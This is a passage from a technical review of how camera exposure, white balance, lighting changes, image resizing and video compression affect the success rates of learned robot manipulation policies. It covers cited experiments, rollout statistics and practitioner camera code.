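The π0.5 results are weak evidence either way, because a policy that succeeds in 3 of 20 rollouts can't lose more than 15 percentage points. Excluding π0.5, the 200-demonstration policies succeeded in 20 of 40 rollouts with fixed settings and 17 of 40 with automatic ones.

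The experiment also tested the mismatch in only one direction. The team had prepared these policies for one fixed setting, so automatic mode gave them images that their training had not covered. The experiment does not show how much the opposite mismatch, recording demonstrations with automatic settings and then locking the camera, would reduce performance. It also does not show whether fixed settings are better when each policy is trained and run in the same mode.

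Even with automatic camera settings, the team's policies scored 18/60, compared with 6/60 for policies trained on images from a conventional simulator. The source of the training images affected the results far more than the camera mode did.

### How much can a few dozen rollouts show?

Robot trials are slow, so many experiments use only ten or twenty rollouts per condition. If a policy's true success rate is p, the number of successes in n rollouts has a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). For ten rollouts at 70%, that is about 1.4 successes. The difference between two such sets of rollouts has a standard deviation of about 2, so a drop from 7/10 to 5/10 could easily be due to chance.

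An operator error caused Cowling's dim-light block for Diffusion Policy to be run a second time, ten minutes after the first. The policy succeeded 7 times out of 10 in both blocks, but the outcome was the same for only 6 of the 10 ball positions, close to the 5.8 expected by chance. Reusing the same positions in both conditions is a common way to reduce noise. It may not have helped much here, although ten pairs are too few to be sure.

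Cowling also simulated how often a standard test (Fisher's exact test, at the 5% level) would detect a true change in success rate. With 10 rollouts per condition, the test would detect a fall from 70% to 40% only 12% of the time. With 40 per condition, that rises to 72%. Even a fall from 50% to 0% would be missed in more than a third of experiments with 10 rollouts per condition.

In the humanoid test, Kim and colleagues observed a gap of about 5 successes between two sets of 60 rollouts, which is about one standard deviation of the difference expected by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of automatic settings on the success rate runs from about −25 to +8 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a serious loss, no effect or a modest gain.

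A standard approximation gives the number of rollouts needed per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂:

n ≈ 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With 60 rollouts per setting, the test could reliably detect a fall from 38% to about 15%. Detecting the observed fall, from 38% to 30%, would take about 500 rollouts per setting, or 1,000 in all. The team recorded 50 human demonstrations of this task in an hour and a half, and at that pace 1,000 rollouts would take about 30 hours. This helps explain why nobody has measured small effects of camera settings on real robots.

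### Darkening the image after the camera

In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) darkened images in software, both in simulation and on a real Franka FR3 arm with a wrist-mounted camera. They multiplied every red, green and blue value by 0.5 just before the policy's own preprocessing. Because this happened after capture, the camera could not compensate for it.

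With a gamma of 2.2, halving the pixel values corresponds to cutting the light by a factor of about 4.6. That makes the test much harsher than Cowling's dim room, where pixel values fell to 97% of their earlier level on the front camera and 81% on the wrist camera. The test is milder than that room would have been with locked cameras, which would have recorded 34% of the earlier level.

The real robot sorted balls, inserted a USB plug, wiped a board and moved chips, with 20 rollouts per task. The project studied touch, so three of the four policies involved it in some way. The table gives average success rates in percent.

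| Policy | Real, normal | Real, halved | Simulated, normal | Simulated, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, vision only | 50.0 | 38.8 | 61.5 | 61.5 |
| SimpleTouch, with touch sensors | 76.3 | 73.8 | 79.5 | 77.8 |
| TacImag, predicts touch from images | 55.0 | 46.3 | 73.8 | 64.5 |
| TacitTouch, trained by a policy with touch | 72.5 | 66.3 | 77.5 | 77.5 |

On the real robot, π0.5 fell from 40 successes out of 80 to 31 when the images were darkened. The confidence interval for that change is about −26 to +4 percentage points, so it could still be chance. But all four policies did worse with darkened images, and their combined success rate fell from 63% to 56%. The policies share tasks and most of their design, so these are not four independent results. Still, darker images probably reduce success when no camera corrects for them. SimpleTouch's success rate fell the least, perhaps because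 darkening the images didn't affect its touch readings.

Multiplying by 0.5 does not add the noise that comes with collecting less light, so a truly underexposed image might harm performance more than was measured here.

### Why do simulated and real tests disagree about lighting?

Much of what robotics researchers believe about lighting comes from tests that change lamps rather than camera settings. Two early tests reached opposite conclusions. In *THE COLOSSEUM*, Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024) altered 14 aspects of 20 simulated tasks and ranked lighting among the three most damaging changes, along with adding extra objects and changing the colour of the object to be handled. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested a real mobile robot and found lighting to be one of the easier changes. Success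 fell from 91.7% to 83.3% under new lamps, but to 45.8% when the camera pointed in a new direction.

Cowling suggests that the camera may explain part of the difference. In a simulator, a lighting change alters the rendered image directly, while a real camera's automatic exposure and white balance offset some of the change before the policy receives the image. If this were the main reason, lighting changes should generally hurt policies a lot in simulators that don't model these adjustments, and only a little on real robots with automatic cameras.

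The explanation is plausible for *THE COLOSSEUM*'s simulated lamps. The benchmark picks random red, green and blue intensities between 0 and 0.5 and applies the same three values to all three lamps around the scene. A draw of (0.5, 0.1, 0.1) makes everything dim and red. A real camera would brighten the image and remove much of the tint.

But Pumacay and colleagues also tested a real arm under a spotlight that changed colour. They trained one copy of a policy on real demonstrations and another in simulation, and tested each in its own setting. Under the coloured light, the two success rates were within 5% of each other. If the real camera had been cancelling most of the colour change, the real robot should have done clearly better than the simulated one. White balance may not have helped much because it applies the same correction to the whole image, and a spotlight colours only part of the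 scene. The check was small, with five real demonstrations per task and two variations of each change.

Xie and colleagues provide stronger evidence against the camera as the main reason lighting changes were among the easier ones. The same was true in a simulator they built, which had no camera to compensate. The variety of the training data may explain more. Their real-robot policy learned from over 115,000 demonstrations, with random changes to brightness, contrast and colour during training. In the simulator, raising the number of training environments from 5 to 100 cut the largest loss from any kind of change from 40 points to less than 10. Their real-robot measurement is rough, however, because with 12 rollouts per lighting condition, a fall of 8 points amounts to one extra failure.

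Both of these studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested policies from before the current generation of VLAs. More recently, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on *LIBERO-Plus*, which adds changes in lighting, camera position and other conditions to LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Changing the lighting lowered success rates by between 6 and 72 percentage points, depending on the model, and moving the camera caused a larger drop in all ten.

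A year later, changed lighting barely lowered scores on this benchmark. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models, which averaged 95.4% under changed lighting, only 2 points below their average on the unmodified tasks, and 58.3% under changed camera views. The simulator still altered the rendered image directly, so the improvement must have come from the models. Lighting affected another new model more. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that it reached 98.2% on the original tasks, 86.8% under changed lighting and 60.9% under changed camera views.

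Whether lighting or camera position affects policies more also depends on how much a benchmark's designers vary each one. LIBERO-Plus moves the camera up to twice as far away, or swings it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees. Lighting changes and camera movements have no common scale, so a finding that lighting is milder than viewpoint is a comparison between the ranges the designers chose.

New lighting can make policies perform worse on real robots. Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, tested a two-armed robot with three cameras on three tasks: turning on a lamp, dispensing soap and folding shorts. Their best policy averaged 81% in the original lighting. That fell to 51% when an extra bulb cast shadows across the workspace, and to 43% when the normal lights were dimmed.

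Neither exposure nor white balance can remove shadows. The dimming result is harder to reconcile with Cowling's, because automatic exposure should have restored much of the brightness. Either the cameras were not compensating fully or something else in the images changed, such as noise or the direction of the light. There is no way to tell without measurements of the images.

Sharma and colleagues also tested three vision networks on the same robot under the same lamps. The choice of network can matter as much as the lamp. The extra bulb lowered one policy's success rate by 47 percentage points and another's by 14, although the second had less room to fall because it started at only 36%.

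The number and position of the cameras can also affect how well a policy handles changed lighting. Fei and colleagues found that a version of the model OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera lost 11 points under changed lighting, while a version without one lost 27. When they replaced the fixed camera's image with plain black, three models that also had a wrist view still succeeded in 43% to 67% of rollouts. They argue that changes in simulated lighting mostly affect the wide view, while the close-up from the wrist stays fairly stable. This may not carry over to real robots with automatic exposure. In Cowling's dim-room test, the wrist image darkened more than the front one, and objects near the gripper can make a wrist camera's exposure swing.

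The table lists the main results as success rates in percent. The rows differ in robots, tasks and the size of the change, so small differences between them mean little.

| Test | Setting | Change in lighting or brightness | Before | After | After a camera move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Real | Coloured lamps, new shadows | 91.7 | 83.3 | 45.8 |
| Fei and colleagues, ten models | Simulated | Lamp colour and direction, highlights, shadows | 76.5–97.6 | 4.4–91.6 | 0.3–66.4 |
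| Wang and colleagues, six models | Simulated | Same benchmark | 97.4 | 95.4 | 58.3 |
| Sharma and colleagues, best policy | Real | Extra bulb | 81.3 | 51.4 | – |
| Sharma and colleagues, best policy | Real | Dimmed lights | 81.3 | 43.1 | – |
| Cowling, four policies | Real | Room 11.5 times dimmer, automatic cameras | 50.0 | 47.5 | – |
| Yang and colleagues, π0.5 | Real | Pixel values halved | 50.0 | 38.8 | – |
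| Yang and colleagues, π0.5 | Simulated | Pixel values halved | 61.5 | 61.5 | 50.0 |

Simulated and real tests both include mild and severe performance losses. In the one case where researchers applied the same change to the pixels in both, π0.5 lost 11 points on the real robot and none in simulation. Cowling's explanation probably holds for changes in overall brightness, and to some extent for an overall tint, because automatic control corrects those, but it can't explain the whole disagreement. The kind of lighting change, the variety of the training data, the vision network and the wrist camera all seem to matter at least as much.

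No published robot experiment appears to have varied exposure time, gain and white balance one at a time while counting successes. A simpler test would answer much of the question by running the same policies in a bright room and a dim room, with automatic and with locked exposure in each. In Cowling's room, locking the exposure would have cut the images' pixel values to about a third of normal. If that lowered success from 50% to 20%, a test with 40 rollouts in each of the four conditions would detect the drop about three times out of four.

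## Why do practitioners lock camera settings, and when is automatic control better?

Locked settings hold exposure time, gain and white balance at fixed values. The same scene under the same light then gives the same pixels, apart from noise, and the camera no longer readjusts when the arm or a white mug moves into view. But every change in room light then changes the images the policy receives.

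There is little direct evidence that locking camera settings improves success rates. In the humanoid test by Kim and colleagues, fixed settings did slightly better than automatic ones, but the difference could be due to chance. The argument for locking is mostly about what it allows practitioners to do.

### Calibration and fair comparison

Kim and colleagues locked their cameras to keep a colour calibration valid. Their simulator took its backgrounds from a phone scan, and the resulting pictures had to match the robot's RealSense camera. The team fitted a 3×3 matrix M much as engineers fit a colour-correction matrix, but photographed the colour chart with both cameras:

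robot colour ≈ M · phone colour

The matrix's nine numbers are correct only for the settings each camera had when the matrix was fitted, so the team turned off automatic exposure and white balance on both the phone and the robot's camera. If the robot's camera later doubled its exposure, all nine numbers would be half what they should be. A white-balance change would affect the colour channels unequally. In the earlier example, a red object made the camera multiply red by 0.58, and a matrix fitted before that change would give simulated images about 1.7 times as much red as they should have.

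Locking also makes evaluations easier to interpret. With automatic settings, a lighting test measures the camera and the policy together, so Cowling recommends locking exposure at its training value when testing the policy's own robustness. A locked camera also serves as a crude light meter. If a fixed grey patch gets brighter in its images from one week to the next, the lighting in the room has probably changed.

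Some teams lock exposure to keep the frame rate steady. Intel's documentation for its robotics software suggests manual exposure because automatic exposure makes the frame rate depend on the light.

Fixing exposure, gain and white balance still leaves other parts of the pipeline free to change. Cowling's front camera also had continuous autofocus and backlight compensation switched on. Autofocus can change sharpness and, with many lenses, slightly change how large objects appear. Raspberry Pi's adaptive contrast curve would also stay active.

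### What published robot code does

Robot scripts derived from Diffusion Policy's code set the RealSense colour camera to an exposure of 120, a gain of 0 and a white balance of 5900 K, which corrects for light close to daylight. Kim and colleagues used 3000 K, which suits warm indoor lamps. Under such lamps, a setting of 5900 K gives the images an orange tint, but this matters little if the demonstrations have the same tint.

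The unit of the 120 is less obvious. In *Exposure time units*, Vilar asked RealSense's support forum whether it meant 120 µs, 1.2 ms or 120 ms. The first reply favoured milliseconds, but a later one pointed to a file that gives microseconds.

An exposure setting of 120 almost certainly means 12 ms. WangYixuan12 (2024), in *single femto process*, adapted Diffusion Policy's camera code to an Orbbec depth camera and documented the exposure unit as 100 µs. Arducam's *Adjust the minimum exposure time* gives the same unit for a USB camera on Linux. An exposure of 120 ms would not fit within the 33 ms frame of a 30 frames-per-second camera, and 120 µs would leave most indoor scenes nearly black. In the same unit, RealSense's default colour exposure of 156 would be a plausible 15.6 ms.

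Copying the exposure number to another camera can make the image far too dark. The RealSense D405, a common wrist camera, has no separate colour sensor and takes its colour image from the depth sensor, as RealSense support explained to Kvuong. RealSense's *Tuning depth cameras for best performance* gives depth exposure in microseconds and the lowest gain as 16, not 0. On a D405, an exposure of 120 would therefore presumably mean 0.12 ms, which is 1% of the intended light and would reduce a grey value of 118 to about 15.

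Even on the right camera, a 12 ms exposure is not ideal under flickering lamps. By the formula given earlier, about 16% of the lamps' brightness variation remains in the image on a European supply and 22% on a North American one. A setting of 100, or 10 ms, would avoid flicker in Europe, and 83, or 8.3 ms, would nearly avoid it in North America.

In WangYixuan12's code, the caller has to choose to lock the camera. If a script gives neither exposure nor gain, the camera goes into automatic mode, and white balance works the same way. The function for setting depth exposure mistakenly sends the exposure value where the gain should go, so it is worth reading the settings back after locking a camera.

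Other projects leave more to the user. In HIL-SERL, a robot practises a task while a person occasionally corrects it. The system's *Training on Franka Arm Walkthrough* has users view the camera images and adjust the crops, "and potentially the exposure", before training. The same cameras also feed a second network that judges whether each attempt succeeded, so a later exposure change could both confuse the policy and corrupt the reward it learns from. The setup guide for SERL, HIL-SERL's predecessor, covers the serial numbers and mounts of two D405 cameras but not their exposure.

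LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source library for robot learning, is often used with cheap USB cameras. The example in Trossen Robotics' *Trossen AI Configuration* sets the index, frame rate and image size of four cameras, and LeRobot examples published by Mintlify add only a compression format. Exposure and white balance then presumably stay as the driver or another program left them. Cowling's rig, which had two automatic cameras, ran LeRobot. The *realsense toolbox*, a separate package for recording from several cameras, turns on automatic colour exposure by default.

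Handheld grippers with a GoPro attached, a design popularised by the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), record demonstrations without a robot, often in many different places. Trossen Robotics' *GoPro Configuration* applies a preset for white balance, sharpness and limits on ISO, the photographic scale for gain. It also turns off electronic stabilisation, which crops and warps each frame differently.

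### What a fixed exposure costs

Kim and colleagues list as a limitation that their policies are sensitive to lighting outside the range captured in the original scan. Their camera settings are locked, so the camera doesn't compensate for changes in light.

The effect of locking camera settings depends on how much the light in the room varies. Cowling's normal-light session used lamps and unscreened daylight, and the workspace readings ranged from 477 to 556 lux over one November morning in Denmark. With locked settings and a gamma of 2.2, going from the lowest reading to the highest would raise a grey pixel from 118 to about 127. Few policies should fail because of that change. If the sun came out and tripled the light, the same pixel would rise from 118 to 194, and pixels that had been above 155 would clip.

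Clipping is the more serious problem because it is irreversible. The white object at 222 in the earlier example would clip if the light increased by more than 36%. Halving the exposure time would lower the object to 162, and it would then clip only if the light rose above 2.7 times its current level. But the sensor would also collect half as many photons, making random noise about 41% larger relative to the signal. Anyone who locks a camera near a window therefore has to accept either noisy images on dull days or clipped ones on bright days.

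### Automatic and manual settings in ImageNet-ES

The most thorough comparison of automatic and manual settings comes from image classification. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built the ImageNet-ES dataset by showing 2,000 ordinary photographs on a large screen in a dark room and rephotographing them with two ceiling lamps either on or off.

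For each of the 1,000 photographs in the test set, the camera took five shots with automatic exposure and one at every combination of three ISO values, three shutter speeds and three apertures, for 27 manual settings. The brightest setting produced a signal about 160,000 times stronger than the darkest. The team then tested 11 existing classifiers on the shots. The table shows the accuracy of five of them in percent.

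| Classifier | Original photos | Automatic exposure | Average of 27 manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

The best manual setting beat automatic exposure for every classifier, by 10 to 48 percentage points. EfficientNet-B0, with about 5 million parameters, was more accurate at its best setting than OpenCLIP-h, with 632 million, was under automatic exposure. The largest models lost the least from poor settings, which is mildly reassuring for VLAs with large vision networks.

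These figures overstate the case for locking. The team picked the best setting by its accuracy on the test pictures themselves, so its score is an upper limit that a user choosing in advance could not count on reaching. Automatic exposure also did suspiciously badly. For 8 of the 11 classifiers, it did worse than the average over a grid of settings that included nearly black and nearly white pictures. One likely reason is that the camera was photographing a glowing screen in a dark room. If it included the dark surroundings when measuring average brightness, it would have overexposed the screen. A robot's table is easier to expose correctly because the same lamps light the table and everything around it.

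The lamp results favour automatic control. Switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 points under automatic exposure, depending on the model, but by 12 to 18 points at the most sensitive manual setting. These figures probably understate the risk of locking a robot's camera settings, because the screen produced its own light and stayed visible with the lamps off.

Baek and colleagues also found that the pictures that worked best were not always the ones people would prefer, and some were so pale that a person would struggle to recognise the object. They argue that camera settings should suit what the model learned from its training data. For a robot policy, that usually means the settings used for the demonstrations, even if the pictures look poor. Similarly, if a flicker filter was set for the wrong mains frequency during recording, Cowling advises leaving it unchanged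 afterwards, because correcting it would create a distribution shift.

By the same logic, locking does not necessarily help a policy that learned from automatic images. The ImageNet-ES results in the table don't test this, because none of those classifiers had trained on pictures from the test camera. In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned ResNet-50 on such pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet-ES rose from 49.6% to 55.8% when these pictures made up half of the training images, whereas simple colour changes in software raised it only to 50.4%.

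### Between locked and automatic

Practitioners can let a camera's automatic control settle and then lock the settings. This gives a reasonable exposure without trial and error, but the result depends on what is in view at the time, as it does with one-off white balance. Doing this once and reusing the recorded values keeps the settings identical in every session. Repeating it each morning compensates for slow changes in daylight, provided the view is the same each time, such as an empty table with a grey card on it.

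On some cameras, it takes extra work to lock the exposure that automatic control has reached. According to *Set shutter speed of D455*, a RealSense support thread, software can't read the colour exposure while automatic exposure is on. To keep that value, a user has to switch to manual and adjust the exposure until a grey card looks as it did under automatic control.

Practitioners can also leave exposure automatic but limit its range. Basler suggests a maximum exposure time of about 5 ms for moving scenes such as a conveyor. Slamcore's *RealSense Configuration*, for software that tracks a robot's position, sets the limit at 8 ms. For the moving wrist camera in the earlier example, 8 ms would keep blur to about 3 pixels. RealSense offers such a limit for its infrared sensors but not for the colour sensor, according to the company's support staff in Vilar's *Auto exposure limits*.

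Limiting exposure time alone controls blur but not brightness, because the camera can still raise the gain. Limiting how far the product of exposure time and gain can vary would also reduce the camera's reaction to objects. If the product could vary only by a factor of √2 either way, the white object that covered a quarter of the view would lower the table's pixel value from 118 to 101 instead of 91. The camera could still compensate for a 41% rise in room light.

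Cameras usually have separate controls for exposure and white balance, so a team can fix one and leave the other automatic. In a room with one kind of lamp, white balance seems safer to fix than exposure, because the brightness may drift but the colour of the light hardly changes. The case for fixing white balance is weaker in daylight, which changes colour with the weather and the time of day.

Restricting the metering region is more promising for a fixed camera. According to *White Balance, AGC, Saturation*, a discussion among RealSense users, the colour camera can hold the brightness of a chosen rectangle at a set value. Suppose that rectangle contains only a matte grey card that the arm never covers. If the card reflects a share ρ of the light L, its linear reading is Y = k·E·ρ·L, where E is exposure time multiplied by gain and k is a constant. The exposure rule then gives

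E_new = E · Y_target / Y = Y_target / (k·ρ·L)

Nothing on the right depends on the objects on the table, so the camera adjusts to changes in the lamps but not to the mug, which is what a policy needs. A wrist camera has no fixed view of the table, but it often has part of the gripper in view, and a grey sticker there could serve the same purpose. However, if the arm shades the card, the camera will brighten the whole picture. There appears to be no published test of this method with a learned policy.

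### Learning to set the exposure

Ordinary automatic exposure reacts only after the picture has become too bright or too dark. *Learned Camera Gain and Exposure Control for Improved Visual Feature Detection* (Tomasi, Wagstaff and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network trained to adjust gain and exposure earlier. It was built for visual odometry, which estimates a vehicle's movement by matching distinctive points between successive images.

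The network receives the last three images and the gain and exposure time used for each, and outputs the settings for the next image. The past settings let it distinguish a darker road from a shorter exposure.

To find good settings to learn from, the team mounted two identical cameras side by side. One used reference settings, and the other used values changed at random by up to 50%. For each moment, software looked at the next four time steps and picked the gain G* and exposure time E* that had produced the most usable points. Training then minimised

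loss = ε · mean|G − G*| + (1 − ε) · mean|E − E*|

where G and E are the network's outputs, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and ε sets how much gain counts. Once the network worked reasonably well, it supplied the reference settings for another round of data collection.

The network learned to let the sky overexpose to expose the road well. In road tests it kept tracking through tunnel entrances and exits, where the competing methods consistently failed.

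A robot arm would need a different measure of a good image, because a picture full of matchable points is not necessarily the best one for grasping a mug. Tomasi and colleagues note that the training target can be changed. The demonstrations would probably also have to be recorded with the same controller, since otherwise the policy would receive unfamiliar images.

### Which choice suits which robot?

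In a closed cell with constant lamps, it makes sense to lock all camera settings, because automatic control has little to correct and can add unwanted variation. The exposure time should match the lamps' flicker period and keep the brightest areas somewhat below clipping. This advice is a judgement based on how cameras work, and no test has shown that following it raises success rates.

The choice is harder in a lab with windows. If the demonstrations already exist, it is safest to keep the camera mode used to record them. Cowling's dim-room test gives some direct support for leaving automatic cameras automatic. For new demonstrations, the simplest solution is to use blinds and lock the settings. Without blinds, fixed white balance and metering on a grey card look like the best compromise, though this is untested. A team that locks the settings without blinds should record demonstrations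 at different times of day, so that the training data include the brightness changes expected in use.

A mobile robot may go from a dim corridor to a sunny window within seconds. With locked settings, a tenfold change in light would multiply or divide pixel values by about 2.8, enough to clip much of the picture or leave it very dark. Automatic exposure with a short maximum exposure time is probably better for such a robot, and white balance may have to stay automatic too if the rooms have different lamps. The demonstrations should then come from several rooms and use the same automatic mode. Hello Robot, which makes a mobile manipulator, lets users of its viewing tool set the wrist camera's exposure to "low", "medium", "auto" or a number.

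Outdoor vehicles can hardly avoid automatic control. If a tunnel is 100 times darker than the road outside, a grey surface with a pixel value of 118 on the road would drop to 15 in the tunnel with a locked camera. Outdoor vehicles also provide the clearest evidence that the built-in controller can be too slow and that a predictive one helps. However, Tomasi and colleagues measured that benefit in tracking image points, not in the decisions of a driving policy.

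## How much do resolution, resizing and compression matter?

Software can still change each frame after a camera's settings are locked. Policies often learn from compressed video but receive uncompressed frames during rollouts, as in Cowling's set-up. The program that shrinks frames to the network's input size may also differ between training and rollouts.

The evidence so far suggests that ordinary compression reduces a policy's performance only slightly. Geometric mismatches, swapped colour channels and very strong compression can reduce it much more.

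### Fitting 640×480 into 224×224

Many VLAs take square images, often 224×224 pixels, while many cameras deliver 640×480. Software can make the image fit in three ways.

Stretching a 640×480 image to 224×224 scales the width by 0.35 and the height by 0.467. Objects become a third taller relative to their width, so a round ball becomes an upright oval. Padding scales both directions by 0.35, which gives 224×168, and adds a 28-pixel bar, usually black, above and below. Centre cropping cuts 80 pixels from each of the left and right sides and scales the remaining square by 0.467. This preserves shapes and keeps more detail, but discards a quarter of the width.

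The table follows two objects through each method. Positions are in pixels from the top left corner.

| Method | Ball 60 pixels across | Mug at (480, 360) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch | 21×28 | (168, 168) | Distorted shapes |
| Pad | 21×21 | (168, 154) | A quarter of the input is blank |
| Centre crop | 28×28 | (187, 168) | A quarter of the view is missing |

All three methods put the centre of the frame at (112, 112), so a mismatch does most harm towards the edges. Suppose a policy learned from stretched images and runs on cropped ones. The mug now appears at 187 instead of 168. In training, a mug at 187 would have been 53 camera pixels further to the right. If the frame spans 80 cm of table, that is an error of almost 7 cm, enough for a gripper to miss. The policy may avoid part of the error by comparing the mug with the gripper, because cropping moves both in the image. But the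 joint readings don't change, so they no longer match the images as they did in training.

No published robot experiment appears to have compared these three methods in matched and mismatched pairs. The closest result concerns a much smaller crop. During evaluation, the code for OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, keeps the central 90% of the image area and enlarges it back to full size. This magnifies everything by about 5% and moves objects near the edge by up to 6 pixels. According to a comment in *openvla_utils.py*, a copy of the code, the crop follows the training software's logic "to avoid distribution shift at test time". OpenVLA's paper doesn't mention the crop. *vla-eval* (2026), which presents a common testing system for VLAs, found that leaving it out lowered the success rate by about 3 percentage points. Some mismatches outside the image lowered success far more. For example, reading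 the robot's own position from the wrong source cut another model's success rate from 97.8% to 42%.

Shrinking an image also loses detail, whichever method the software uses. If the frame spans 80 cm of table, each pixel covers 1.25 mm when the image is 640 pixels wide and 3.6 mm when it is 224 pixels wide. A resolution of 3.6 mm per pixel is ample for picking up a ball but coarse for inserting a plug, unless a wrist camera gives a closer view.

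Some evidence suggests that the loss is tolerable. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) gave vision-language models the same questions with images of 224×224 and 560×480. The scores changed slightly, mostly on fine-grained questions about an object's attributes, state or symmetry, but these models answered questions and did not control robots. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), which describes the winning entry in a contest of simulated household tasks, found no meaningful difference between rendering images at 224×224 and rendering them at 720×720 before shrinking them. The policy presumably received small images either way, so this small experiment doesn't show how much resolution a policy needs.

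### Interpolation and antialiasing

Shrinking a row of 640 pixels to 224 leaves one output pixel for every 2.86 input pixels, and programs compute the output pixels in different ways. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest input pixel. Bilinear interpolation averages the two closest pixels in each direction, giving the closer one more weight. For a point 30% of the way from a pixel with value 100 to one with value 200, it gives 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 200 = 130. Bicubic and Lanczos interpolation use more neighbours and give some of them negative weights, which keeps edges sharper.

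Plain bilinear interpolation still skips some pixels when it shrinks an image this much. Antialiasing prevents this by widening the filter. If s is the shrink factor and d the distance to an input pixel, the pixel's weight is proportional to

max(0, 1 − |d|/s)

If a black cable on a white table is one pixel wide in the camera's image, shrinking the image with nearest-neighbour interpolation keeps the cable at full contrast in 35% of positions and loses it in the rest. Bilinear interpolation without antialiasing loses it in about 30% of positions. With antialiasing, the cable never disappears but keeps only about 18% to 35% of its contrast. In images from a moving wrist camera, the cable would flicker with the first two methods and stay faint but steady with antialiasing.

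Resizing methods with the same name can also work differently in different programs. The bilinear method in Pillow, a common Python image library, applies antialiasing when shrinking an image, but OpenCV's bilinear method does not. *SysNoise* (2023) measured the effect by training ResNet-50 image classifiers with one resizing method and testing them with others. The table gives some of the accuracies in percent.

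| Trained with | Tested with Pillow bilinear | OpenCV bilinear | OpenCV nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6 | 75.3 | 72.1 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.8 | 76.7 | 75.2 |
| OpenCV nearest | 74.8 | 76.1 | 76.1 |
| Random mix of methods | 76.2 | 76.4 | 75.8 |

Switching between the two bilinear versions led to a loss of about 1 point. The largest loss, 4.5 points, came from training on smooth images and testing on jagged ones. The reverse led to a loss of only 1.3 points.

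*SysNoise* also tested object detectors, which are closer to robot policies because they must locate objects. With one common detector, changing the resizing method lowered average precision by 1.1 points on average and 3.2 at worst, while changing the JPEG decoder lowered it by only 0.02 points. Classifiers were more sensitive to the decoder. A ResNet-50 trained on images decoded with Pillow lost 1.1 points on images decoded with the video tool FFmpeg. Decoders differ because some use faster, approximate arithmetic.

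Larger models generally lost less, except when images were converted to a video colour format and back. ResNet-50 then lost only 0.1 points, while the largest vision transformers lost 0.9 to 1 point. This could matter for VLAs, most of which use vision transformers.

### Swapped red and blue

Swapping the red and blue colour channels changes pixels far more than any resizing method does. An orange ball at (230, 150, 90) becomes (90, 150, 230), which is blue. Greys stay the same and greens change little, so a person may not notice the error in a picture of a black gripper over a white table. In Cowling's task, the green ball would still have looked green and the two red ones would have turned blue, and a policy might have coped. But a policy choosing between a red block and a blue block would probably pick the wrong one.

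Kristo_Kakkum described such a case on a mobile robot in *Stretch 3 deep perception image red color missing*. The robot's demonstration program failed to detect tennis balls and cardboard boxes correctly, although the same detector worked on still images and the camera's own output had all its colours. A reply attributed the missing red to the program's failure to convert the image back to red-first order after an OpenCV step. The detection failures fit this explanation, since swapping red and blue turns yellow-green balls turquoise and brown boxes blue.

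If the training code and the live code swap the colour channels in the same way, a policy trained from scratch should perform just as well as it would without the swap. A pretrained vision network would be at some disadvantage, because it first learned from photographs with normal colours.

### Compressed demonstrations, uncompressed rollouts

JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns. It then rounds the strengths of the patterns, rounding the finest ones most heavily. Video codecs (programs that compress and decompress video) do something similar, and also store most frames as differences from other frames.

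According to Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, LeRobot records with the AV1 codec by default, with a complete frame every two frames and a quality factor of 30, where 0 is the best. It stores colour at half the resolution of brightness in each direction. In Hugging Face's *Scaling robotics datasets with video encoding*, these settings reduced a 640×480 robot recording to 5.6% of the size of the original image files. The decoded frames had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 39.8 decibels, a measure defined as

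PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / e)

where e is the typical error of a pixel value. That makes e about 2.6 levels out of 255. For comparison, doubling the exposure moves a mid-grey pixel by 44 levels or more. Shrinking the frame to 224×224 then averages several pixels into one, which probably removes part of the remaining error.

The choice of decoder also makes a small difference. In *Backend Performance Comparison for Different VCodecs*, two video-reading libraries for LeRobot differed by 0.1 decibels on AV1 video and 0.9 decibels on another format.

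Hugging Face reports that policies trained on its compressed videos performed on par with policies trained on separate images. *V-CAGE* (2026) gives numbers for a similar comparison. It trained π0.5 on simulated demonstrations of four long tasks, once with the original images and once with video that took up at least 93% less space. It used the strongest compression that a model of human vision predicted would be barely noticeable. Each policy attempted each task 100 times.

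| Task | Trained on originals | Trained on compressed video |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket checkout | 54% | 52% |
| Packing bread | 54% | 50% |
| Packing stationery | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting into drawers | 25% | 28% |

In total, the policies succeeded 233 and 230 times out of 400. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 6.5 percentage points to a gain of 5, so compression at this level probably has no large effect.

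The main test on a real arm is less informative. *Robo-DM* (2025) compressed 335 demonstrations from 5.8 GB to 77 MB and trained a policy to pick up a stuffed tiger and put it in a bowl. The policy succeeded in all 15 attempts, but with so few attempts the true success rate could be as low as 78%. *Robo-DM* also trained no policy on the original images for comparison, and a stuffed tiger is a large, colourful target that remains easy to see after compression.

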